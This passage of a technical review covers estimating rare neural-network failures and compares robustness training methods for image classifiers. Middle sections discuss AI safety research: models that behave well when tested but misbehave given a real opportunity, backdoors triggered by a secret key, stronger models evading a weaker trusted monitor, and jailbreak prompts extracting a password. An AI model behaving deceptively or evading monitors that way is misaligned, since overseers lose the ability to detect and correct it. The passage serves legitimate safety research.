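Here $S$ is the set of activations for which the target token ranks first. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that give an activation in $S$ form a single interval, so a program can sort the $a$'s once and count the matches without checking each pair.

Suppose the target appears only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the true probability is one in 100 million. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 will have a large $a$ and about 6.6 a large $b$, but almost certainly none will have both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 43 successes out of 4.3 billion combinations, which is one in 100 million. The method gains nothing if the output depends on $a$ alone. It also fails if $a$ and $b$ aren't independent. If a large $a$ never occurs with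 a large $b$, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still one in 100 million.

### How the estimators compare

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and extrapolation on three small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, with one, two and four layers. Their eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, with every token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) random inputs to find the true probability of each output token, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use about 65,536 ($2^{16}$) model calls. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and finalized them before trying the other four, to avoid tuning them to the distributions used for testing.

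They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$. The score is 0 for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average score over all eight distributions, and lower is better. The best constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
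|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the shortfall | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD at every model size. The independent-token method did worse as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Extra samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's assumption of independence is its main limitation.

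This scoring rule is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer doesn't know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore reruns the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting in activation space was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token.

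When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better than splitting. A developer who mainly fears missing a danger might reasonably prefer QLD's bias. For the rarest tokens, though, the "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the standard error is 48%.

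### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

All of those tests vary the input and always take the model's most probable next token. Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and vary the response. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

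Another language model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. But only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged response from Olmo-3-7B, so the judge probably flags safe responses less often than that, at least for Olmo.

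To estimate these probabilities with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model as the proposal. They shift its internal activations toward harmful compliance, then bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or switching back to the original partway through a response. They choose the settings that should give the most stable importance weights. Their method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$.

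They then had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it a more effective attack. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling can't check the smallest estimates, but it did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful responses quickly. A low failure rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a close paraphrase will also have a low failure rate.

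Yang and colleagues can measure much rarer responses because they fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the event more often. They need only a smooth signal that tends to rise with the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behavior to build and tune their proposal. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. Yang and colleagues also penalize the copy for moving too far from the original, because otherwise it might learn a single way of failing and ignore the rest.

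They tested this method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently. In the setting that was easiest to check, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than $10^{-7}$, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The method can still miss a kind of failure that the chosen signal doesn't reward, and the weights of the observed samples won't show that it is missing.

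### Training on failures that sampling can find

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy for choosing actions by trial and error. Developers commonly give the system a penalty of 1 when it enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so it may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid such states. A penalty on the *violation rate* can discourage unsafe actions before an accident happens. At each step, a program samples states near the current one, checks whether the policy's action in each would break a stated safety rule, and subtracts the share of violations from the reward. If a robot's policy would drive it into a wall from 12 of 100 nearby positions, the penalty is 0.12, even if the robot hasn't hit anything.

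This penalty is a volume objective over a small neighborhood, so it has the usual limit that 100 samples will almost never include a violation that occurs in one nearby state in a million. CVaR training, which researchers have tried on image classifiers, gives extra weight to the worst cases in the sample, but it can't do this for cases the sample missed.

Importance sampling makes rare cases more likely to appear. If a smooth loss $\ell$ replaces the yes-or-no test, the slope of the estimated failure probability is

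$$\nabla_\theta \hat\mu \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i)), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

To lower this estimate, a developer searches for inputs on which the model fails and trains it to do better on them. Wu and Hilton observe that this is essentially adversarial training. The main difference is the weight $p/q$, which reduces the influence of inputs that are unlikely under the original distribution. This weighting suits a developer who expects ordinary users, but an attacker has no reason to choose likely inputs. When failures are very rare, this way of training on a volume objective requires the same search as training on a worst-case objective. If the search finds no failures, there are none to train on under either objective.

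Another approach is to train a model so that its rare failures are easier to predict. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst risk in a large deployment from the highest risk scores in a small test. They plot those scores against the logarithm of how often the model reaches them, fit a straight line and extend it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that such forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. But they can be too low if the small test misses a rare group of very risky inputs.

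To correct this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model on the squared difference between the forecast from a small set of inputs and the highest scores in a larger set. On its own, this loss often made the models more predictable by making them riskier. The researchers therefore block any part of an update that would raise the risk on an input.

In one experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model had to keep a one-token password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult jailbreaks, and a few contained strings optimized to extract the password. Fine-tuning lowered the chance of a leak on the worst held-out prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude, as much as training directly against leaks did. It also reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold, while direct training reduced it less than 20-fold. Fine-tuning changed the model's behavior in ordinary conversation less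 than a hundredth as much as direct training did.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning. A policy had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which were densely packed in about 0.15% of layouts and absent from the rest. A test on 100 layouts would usually include no layouts with traps, while a deployment on 2,000 would include about three. Fine-tuning reduced the policy's worst-case regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible policy, by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training on the same layouts.

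Both experiments are small, and the larger training sets already contained the dangerous inputs. The held-out tests used new passwords and new layouts, but no new kinds of attack. The experiments show that a model can learn to handle a rare, known danger without much change to its other behavior.

### Training against failures that no search can find

Extrapolation could in principle be used to lower the probability of a failure without anyone finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference between estimating a probability and finding an example with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. If a model outputs the SHA-256 string of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular string, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives $2^{-256}$.

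The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, applies this reasoning to catastrophic behavior in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are too large at the same time, and each is too large on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, so random sampling will practically never produce an example. But the individual frequencies are easy to measure, and training can lower them. Halving all 20 would cut the estimated probability about a millionfold.

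The center is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well when it detects signs of testing and misbehaves when it detects a real opportunity. A search for bad inputs will miss this if it never produces a convincing enough imitation of the opportunity. But such a model would still have a small chance of mistaking a test for a real opportunity. A well-behaved model has a far smaller chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, because a catastrophic action is usually complicated. A rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore be enough to tell the two models apart. Developers would estimate the probability that a team of testers' methods could produce a bad input, and train the model to lower that probability, instead of asking whether the team found such an input.

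When a search for harmful inputs fails, another option is latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful activations instead. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares it to sampling from a particular model of the activations: real activations plus Gaussian noise.

So far, extrapolation has worked best on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer without running inputs through the network. They track the distribution's averages, its correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a Gaussian. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 10 to 100 times lower than random sampling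 for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. The method's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities near one in 600,000, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require. It beat every alternative tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/5{,}695$.

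Wu and colleagues could also train on their estimates, because the estimates change smoothly with the network's weights. They trained a small network to imitate a larger random one, and this worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as training moved the weights away from their random starting values. The experiment did not train a network to avoid a rare failure, and whether the approach can make a language model safer remains untested.

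### Where extrapolation could fail

A low estimate might reflect a mistake in the extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes an apparently random bit from its input, then computes the same bit again and checks whether the two match. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time can discard information about where the first bit came from, treat the two as independent, and put the chance of a match at 50%. In a safety test, the same kind of error could make a failure that always happens look rare. Training on the estimate could make this worse, because weight changes that increase the error lower the loss as effectively as changes that remove the failure. QLD's errors on small transformers show that mistaken independence assumptions already matter in practice.

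The method also needs a test $C$ that recognizes a catastrophe. The center suggests having a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action, with extra time and the ability to run experiments. A stronger model might still find harmful actions that this examiner has no chance of recognizing. If a model took only those actions, its estimated risk would be close to zero. The estimate also won't distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones if harmless models trigger false alarms more often than a deceptive model makes a mistake.

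Even a correct estimate of how often a model misbehaves can understate the danger of a hidden trigger. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a secret 256-bit key. Under any input distribution written without knowledge of the key, the probability of misbehavior is about $2^{-256}$, but anyone who has the key can cause the misbehavior every time. Protecting against that person would require removing the part of the model that checks for the key. Training to lower the probability of misbehavior would have almost no effect on that part, because the probability is already negligible. A loss based on the logarithm of the probability would give more weight to such small values, provided that the estimator could detect the mechanism.

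The center acknowledges a version of this problem. A deceptive model might wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve after its release, and no tester could produce that solution in advance. For such cases, the center hopes to build into the estimate any information the model has about its future inputs, but it has only rough ideas about how to do this.

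Accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for every network. The center replies that developers don't need a method that general, because a trained network is the product of a known process, and the information that made its weights dangerous must have been available during training. The center proposes to start with an estimate suited to random weights and update it alongside the network during training. Wu and colleagues have shown that the initial estimate works for some random networks, but nobody has yet shown how to update it.

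## On image classifiers, which objective works better?

Which objective works better depends on whether the classifier will face random noise or an attacker. Training on random noise preserves more accuracy on ordinary and slightly noisy images, but gives almost no protection against a deliberate attack. Adversarial training protects against attacks and strong noise, but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Image classifiers allow the most direct comparison of the two objectives, because researchers can train the same network both ways, with the same limit on the perturbation, and run the same tests on the results.

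Zhang and colleagues did this for 229 models, covering 13 training methods, seven image datasets and ten network designs. Except on MNIST, the training perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How each method picks its training images

Noise training is the simplest method. The developer adds one random perturbation to each image, usually drawn evenly from the permitted range, and trains on the result. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) derived this procedure from a volume objective. A single sample gives a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails on one image, but the errors largely cancel over a big training set. Most of the total loss also comes from a few images on which the classifier fails often, and sampling measures those well. One sample per image is therefore enough,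 so noise training takes no more compute than ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues defend the average-case objective with an example from medical imaging. Suppose no attack can fool a network on 80% of scans, but ordinary equipment noise often causes errors on the other 20%. That network would misdiagnose many patients, so Wang and colleagues would prefer one that is right under 95% of random perturbations across all scans, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

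CVaR training, the method of Robey and colleagues, draws several random perturbations of each image and trains on the worst of them. It first has to find the threshold $\alpha$ above which the worst fraction $p$ of the losses lie. If $\ell_k$ is the loss on the $k$th of $M$ perturbations and $\eta$ is a step size, the program repeats this update several times:

$$\alpha \;\leftarrow\; \alpha - \eta\left(1 - \frac{1}{pM}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\ell_k \ge \alpha\}\right)$$

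With 20 perturbations and $p = 0.1$, two losses should be above the threshold $\alpha$. If five are, the expression in brackets is $1 - 5/2 = -1.5$, so $\alpha$ rises. If only one is, the expression is 0.5, so $\alpha$ falls. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed $\alpha$, ignoring perturbations whose losses are below it.

The search for $\alpha$ is convex however complicated the network is, so unlike a search for the worst perturbation, it can't get stuck at a poor solution. But with 20 sampled perturbations, setting $p$ to 5% or less amounts to training on the worst one in the sample.

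*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the standard search in adversarial training. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has moved more than 8/255 from the original, the program returns it to that limit, a step called "projection". Zhang and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 on most of their image collections and train the network on the final image.

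A hybrid method called AT-PR uses this search to reduce the volume of errors. It runs PGD from several starting points and collects five candidate errors for each image. It then looks for the largest region around each candidate in which every point is also an error, and trains on the candidate with the largest region. Fixing that error should remove more of the error volume than fixing an isolated one.

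### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network design. The third column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with the same limit of 8/255. The next two columns give probabilistic robustness (PR) when uniform random noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.03 or 0.12.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
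|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced a variant called KL-PGD to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the training loss. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, without using the correct label. Training then proceeds as with PGD. Accuracy fell by less than two points under AutoAttack and rose by almost four on clean images.

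After noise training, fewer than one in a hundred small random perturbations cause an error, but AutoAttack still finds an error near every test image. This is possible because, in high dimensions, errors can lie close to an image while filling very little of the space around it. Adversarial training moves errors farther from the images, which usually makes random noise less likely to reach them too. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness (PR), while training for PR does not protect against attacks.

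Adversarial training also led to higher PR under other kinds of noise. For Gaussian noise at 0.12, the PGD-trained network had a PR of 91.54%, compared with 70.46% for a network trained on Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often, the figures were 91.29% and 65.16%. But the adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested did worse in Gaussian noise than an ordinary one.

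CVaR training looked better against a weak attack than a strong one. The network classified 33.45% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under AutoAttack or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Training had apparently made errors harder for PGD to find without removing them. Even the protection against PGD varies with the setup. The CVaR network that Robey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified only 0.71% of images correctly under PGD.

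### Is robustness to noise really free?

The PR figures count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. The PGD-trained network's PR of 99.63% therefore excludes the 16% of clean images it gets wrong. Someone choosing a classifier would probably care more about the share of all images it gets right in noise. Zhang and colleagues don't report that share, but multiplying clean accuracy by PR gives a rough estimate. This estimate leaves out images that the network gets right only after noise is added, which should be few.

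| Training method | Noise up to 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 72% | 58% | 45% |
| Uniform noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| CVaR | 89% | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| AT-PR | 86% | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| PGD | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| KL-PGD | 87% | 86% | 85% | 83% |

By this estimate, at a noise level of 0.03, the limit used in training, adversarial training with PGD is about ten points worse than uniform-noise training, and also worse than no robustness training. It overtakes uniform-noise training between 0.08 and 0.10, and leads by about 13 points at 0.12. Adversarial training is therefore most useful against noise when the noise is much stronger than the training perturbations.

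The type of training noise also matters. The network trained on Gaussian noise beats PGD training at the three lower levels and roughly ties it at 0.12. One likely reason is that Gaussian noise is stronger than uniform noise at the same nominal level. At 0.12, the ordinary network's PR is 30.60% in Gaussian noise and 47.07% in uniform noise. When the test noise is also Gaussian, the estimate at 0.12 is about 66% for Gaussian-noise training and 77% for PGD training, so adversarial training is again better once the noise is strong enough.

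Larger networks already trained on other images lose less to noise. Zhang and colleagues also trained five vision transformers, which process an image as small patches, on CIFAR-10. At 0.12, the same estimate is higher with uniform-noise training than with PGD training for four of the five. For the largest, it is about 89% with noise training and 86% with PGD. For the smallest, the two results are within half a percentage point of each other.

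Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on noisy versions of all test images, and their ranking is the reverse of the one based on PR. On CIFAR-10 with noise up to 8/255, the network trained with CVaR classified 93.77% of noisy images correctly, compared with 84.15% for PGD training. The share of images classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations was 88.55% for CVaR training, 82.32% for PGD training and 79.19% for noise training.

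Zhang and colleagues object that this count includes images the network had misclassified to begin with. They argue that a network isn't usefully robust if it keeps giving the same wrong answer. But Robey and colleagues compare each prediction with the correct label, so their measure counts a repeated wrong answer as a failure. Leaving those images out hides how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

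This disagreement doesn't explain why the two studies also differ on CVaR against noise training. Zhang and colleagues found that noise training beat CVaR on clean accuracy and on PR at every noise level, and took a twentieth of the time. Their CVaR network had a clean accuracy of 89.91%, about four points below that of Robey and colleagues' network. Robey and colleagues tuned $p$ for each dataset, so the benefit of CVaR may depend heavily on the choice of $p$.

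### Why noise training carries over better to new images

Adversarial training has a larger gap between training and test results. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on 97% of its training images but only 47% of test images. Zhang and colleagues found a 25-point gap for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack.

Noise accuracy shows the same pattern. At 0.03, the gap between training and test images was 4.83 points after uniform-noise training and 11.40 after PGD training. These gaps evidently include images that the networks misclassified even without noise, because adding 11.40 to the PGD network's test PR of 99.63% would give more than 100%. If so, accuracy in noise falls from roughly 98% on training images to 93% on test images after uniform-noise training, and from roughly 95% to 84% after PGD training.

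A theoretical explanation starts from *algorithmic stability*, which is how little the trained network changes if the developer replaces one training image. A stable method can't depend much on the details of any one image, so it should do about as well on new ones. Zhang and colleagues use a bound of this kind for adversarial training, with $n$ training images and $T$ updates:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} + \frac{2G^2 + nGJ}{B(n-1)}\,T$$

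$G$ limits how fast the loss changes as the weights change, and $B$ limits how fast the loss's slope changes. $J$ allows for sudden jumps in the slope, which occur because a small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one. Training then pushes the weights in a different direction. For a fixed number of updates, adding training images shrinks the rest of the bound toward zero, but the part with $J$ levels off at $GJT/B$.

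In noise training, the random perturbations don't depend on the weights, so the average loss changes smoothly and $J$ is zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that this also applies to CVaR training. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a bound on the gap that grows with the logarithm of the network's size for noise training and with its square root for worst-case training. These are all upper limits, so they are consistent with the measured gaps but don't prove that adversarial training must have a larger gap.

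Several adversarial methods reduce the gap by penalizing differences between the network's predictions on the original and perturbed images. TRADES, for example, lowered the gap under attack from 25 points to 16 and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.99%, with almost the same clean accuracy as PGD training.

A small gap means only that the network does about as well on new images as on training images under the same kind of perturbation. Ordinary training has a gap of only 2.54 points at 0.12 because the network does badly on both. A network with a small gap can also still be vulnerable to novel attacks, the shortfall that Dai and colleagues attribute to too small a threat set. Noise training has the smaller gap of the two methods, yet it fails completely when an attacker chooses the perturbation, even within the limit used in training.

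### Can adversarial training aim at volume instead?

Since adversarial training already improves PR, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to raise it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, offers a test of that idea. Its method, PAT, starts from a distribution of attacks $x'$ around an image $x$:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-c_1\|x'-x\|^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(c_2\,\ell(x')\big)$$

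The first factor is larger for images close to the original, and the second is larger for images with a high loss $\ell$. To draw from this distribution, the program starts with a completely random image and takes 100 steps. Each step adds a little noise, then moves the image closer to the original and toward a higher loss. Unlike PGD, this procedure, called *Langevin dynamics*, has no fixed limit on how far a pixel value can move.

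PAT then gives each attack a weight proportional to $\exp(-c_2\ell(x'))$. This exactly cancels the factor that favored high losses, leaving only the distance factor, which describes Gaussian noise. With enough attacks per image, the weighted average equals the average over random noise. In theory, PAT therefore trains on random noise through importance sampling, using the attacks as the proposal distribution.

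The researchers ran a different version. To save time, it generates one attack per image and calculates the weights across a batch of 256 images. With the theoretical $c_2$ of 0.42, an image with a loss of 10 would get about 1.5% of the weight of an image with a loss of zero, so the hardest images would barely affect training. The researchers avoid this by using 0.001 in the weights instead. The image with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of the image with a loss of zero, so the weighted average is nearly an ordinary average.

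With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PR at a noise scale of 0.2 was 77.03% after PGD training and 80.62% after PAT. Accuracy under a PGD attack was lower with PAT, at 32.53% compared with 45.80%, while clean accuracy barely differed. The trade-off was similar for a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. PR rose from 58.99% to 67.12%, and accuracy under attack fell from 24.04% to 17.26%. At a noise scale of 0.1, however, PAT improved PR by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by about a fifth of a point on CIFAR-100.

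These results count against the suggestion that methods aimed at PR are unnecessary, at least for strong noise. They also show that, within adversarial training, improving one kind of robustness can reduce the other. A developer who expects strong noise and no attacker might accept losing 13 points under attack to gain less than four points of PR, but for most other uses the loss outweighs the gain.

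Tests in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* suggest that the sampling matters more than the down-weighting of extreme attacks, which the paper presents as essential. Without down-weighting, the CIFAR-10 network already showed most of the change, with a PR of 79.81% and an accuracy under attack of 32.15%. Down-weighting seemed to matter more on the larger CIFAR-100 network, where it raised PR from 63.98% to 67.12%.

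Weights this close to equal would not normally have so large an effect, and some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. When the researchers added the same weights to a one-step attack, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 42.63% for one network and stayed near zero for the other three. They attribute these uneven results to the one-step attack, which explores too little for the weights to work properly.

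PAT's experiments also leave out noise training, although that is the objective its theory approximates. Its improvement in PR is therefore measured only against other adversarial methods. It is unknown whether PAT would beat training on strong Gaussian noise, which requires no search.

In the PAT experiments, AT-PR's clean accuracy was 1.7 points below that of PGD training, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' earlier benchmark it was about 2.5 points above. Differences of a few points between these methods may therefore come more from the training setup than from the objective. The difference between noise training and adversarial training under AutoAttack is far too large for that explanation.

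### Limits that no training method can beat

Some of the loss in accuracy from worst-case robustness would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect search. Robey and colleagues analyze two classes of points that each form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. For any tolerance above zero, the best tolerance-based linear classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible without perturbations by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With a tolerance of zero, the difference doesn't shrink as $d$ grows.

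The reason is that random perturbations, like the noise in the half-space example, move a point only slightly toward a boundary. With 3,072 dimensions and perturbations drawn evenly from a ball, 99% of them move a point toward a given flat boundary by less than about 4% of the ball's radius. A classifier that may fail on 1% of perturbations therefore needs to keep the boundary only that far from the point, while a worst-case classifier needs to keep it a full radius away.

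Real classes overlap in more complicated ways, and some images have no certain label. More than a third of CIFAR-10 images received differing labels when several people classified them. The *Bayes error* is the error rate of an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of every label for every image and picks the likeliest. No training method can do better on average:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_k \Pr(y=k \mid x)\,\big]$$

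*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) extends this limit to classifiers that must also label nearby points consistently. A classifier succeeds on an input only if it labels that input correctly and gives a different label to at most a fraction $\rho$ of nearby points. The best possible accuracy on this measure is at least as high as the best possible worst-case accuracy, and it rises as $\rho$ increases.

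Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the correct label changes at 5, and a perturbation can move an input by up to 1. Every label is certain, so the ordinary Bayes error is zero. But a classifier judged on its worst case fails on every input within 1 of the boundary, which limits its accuracy to 80%. With a tolerance of 10%, it fails only on inputs within 0.8 of the boundary, where more than a tenth of an input's neighborhood is on the other side. This raises the limit to 84%, and a tolerance of 25% raises it to 90%.

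The optimal classifier under a tolerance gives each input the most common label in its neighborhood, much like the majority vote in randomized smoothing. Zhang and Sun also prove that wherever this classifier meets the tolerance, no perturbation within some smaller neighborhood can change its answer. In the example, an input that meets a 10% tolerance is fully protected out to 0.8. The protected neighborhood can be much smaller in many dimensions. For the flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, an input that just meets a 1% tolerance is protected only within about 4% of the original radius.

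## What does certified training guarantee, and what does it cost?

Certified training produces classifiers for which developers can prove, image by image, that no perturbation in a specified set changes the prediction. The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the best certified methods lose roughly 10 percentage points of accuracy when the guarantee covers changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value, and more than 35 points when it covers changes of up to 8/255.

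For a new, unlabeled image, the proof shows that the prediction stays the same throughout the neighborhood, but the prediction could still be wrong.

### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

Most of the classifiers in this research consist of linear layers, which compute weighted sums, and *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. If we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and its worst case over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. But if 50 units could each be on or off, there are up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard.

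Adversarial training relies on a search for the worst-case input, and that search can fail even on a small network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on an image of a handwritten eight, using 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed perturbations found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

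Certified training avoids such misses by minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead.

### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) calculates, for every number inside the network, an interval that is certain to contain it. Suppose that each input $z_j$ to a linear layer lies within $r_j$ of a center $\mu_j$. The layer's $i$th output is $\sum_j W_{ij}z_j + b_i$. Moving $z_j$ by up to $r_j$ changes this sum by at most $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, and an attacker can choose the directions so that all the changes add up. The output's center and radius are therefore

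$$\mu_i' = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\mu_j + b_i, \qquad r_i' = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j$$

A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval:

$$[l,\,u] \;\to\; [\max(0,l),\, \max(0,u)]$$

Repeating these two steps through the network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

As an example, take a classifier with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Its output is a margin $m$, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so the prediction is right when $m$ is positive:

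$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \quad m = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.2$$

The original input is $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0.4$, which gives a margin of 0.5. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
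| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $m$ | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

The IBP interval for $m$ is sound, because it contains every margin the attacker can cause. The true margin never falls below 0.1, so the prediction is safe, but IBP can't prove this because its interval is loose and includes negative numbers. The interval is loose because IBP treats the neurons as if they could vary independently. It combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.4$, with the highest value of $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.6$.

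Developers train on the bound by putting the worst margin in the interval into the usual loss, which for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. In the example, the true worst-case loss is 0.644 and the IBP loss is 0.744. If the search in adversarial training stopped halfway to the worst input, at $x_1 = 0.55$ and $x_2 = 0.35$, training would minimize a lower loss of 0.554.

IBP intervals are often so wide at the start of training that the network can't learn from them. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with the ordinary loss and no perturbation, then gradually enlarge the perturbation and shift half the weight to the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the share of test images with a proof to 32%, from a previous best of about 22%.

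### How a loose bound becomes tight

Gowal and colleagues found that the network adapts during training until the interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds are nearly exact. Researchers had generally expected certified training to need tighter bounds that require more computation.

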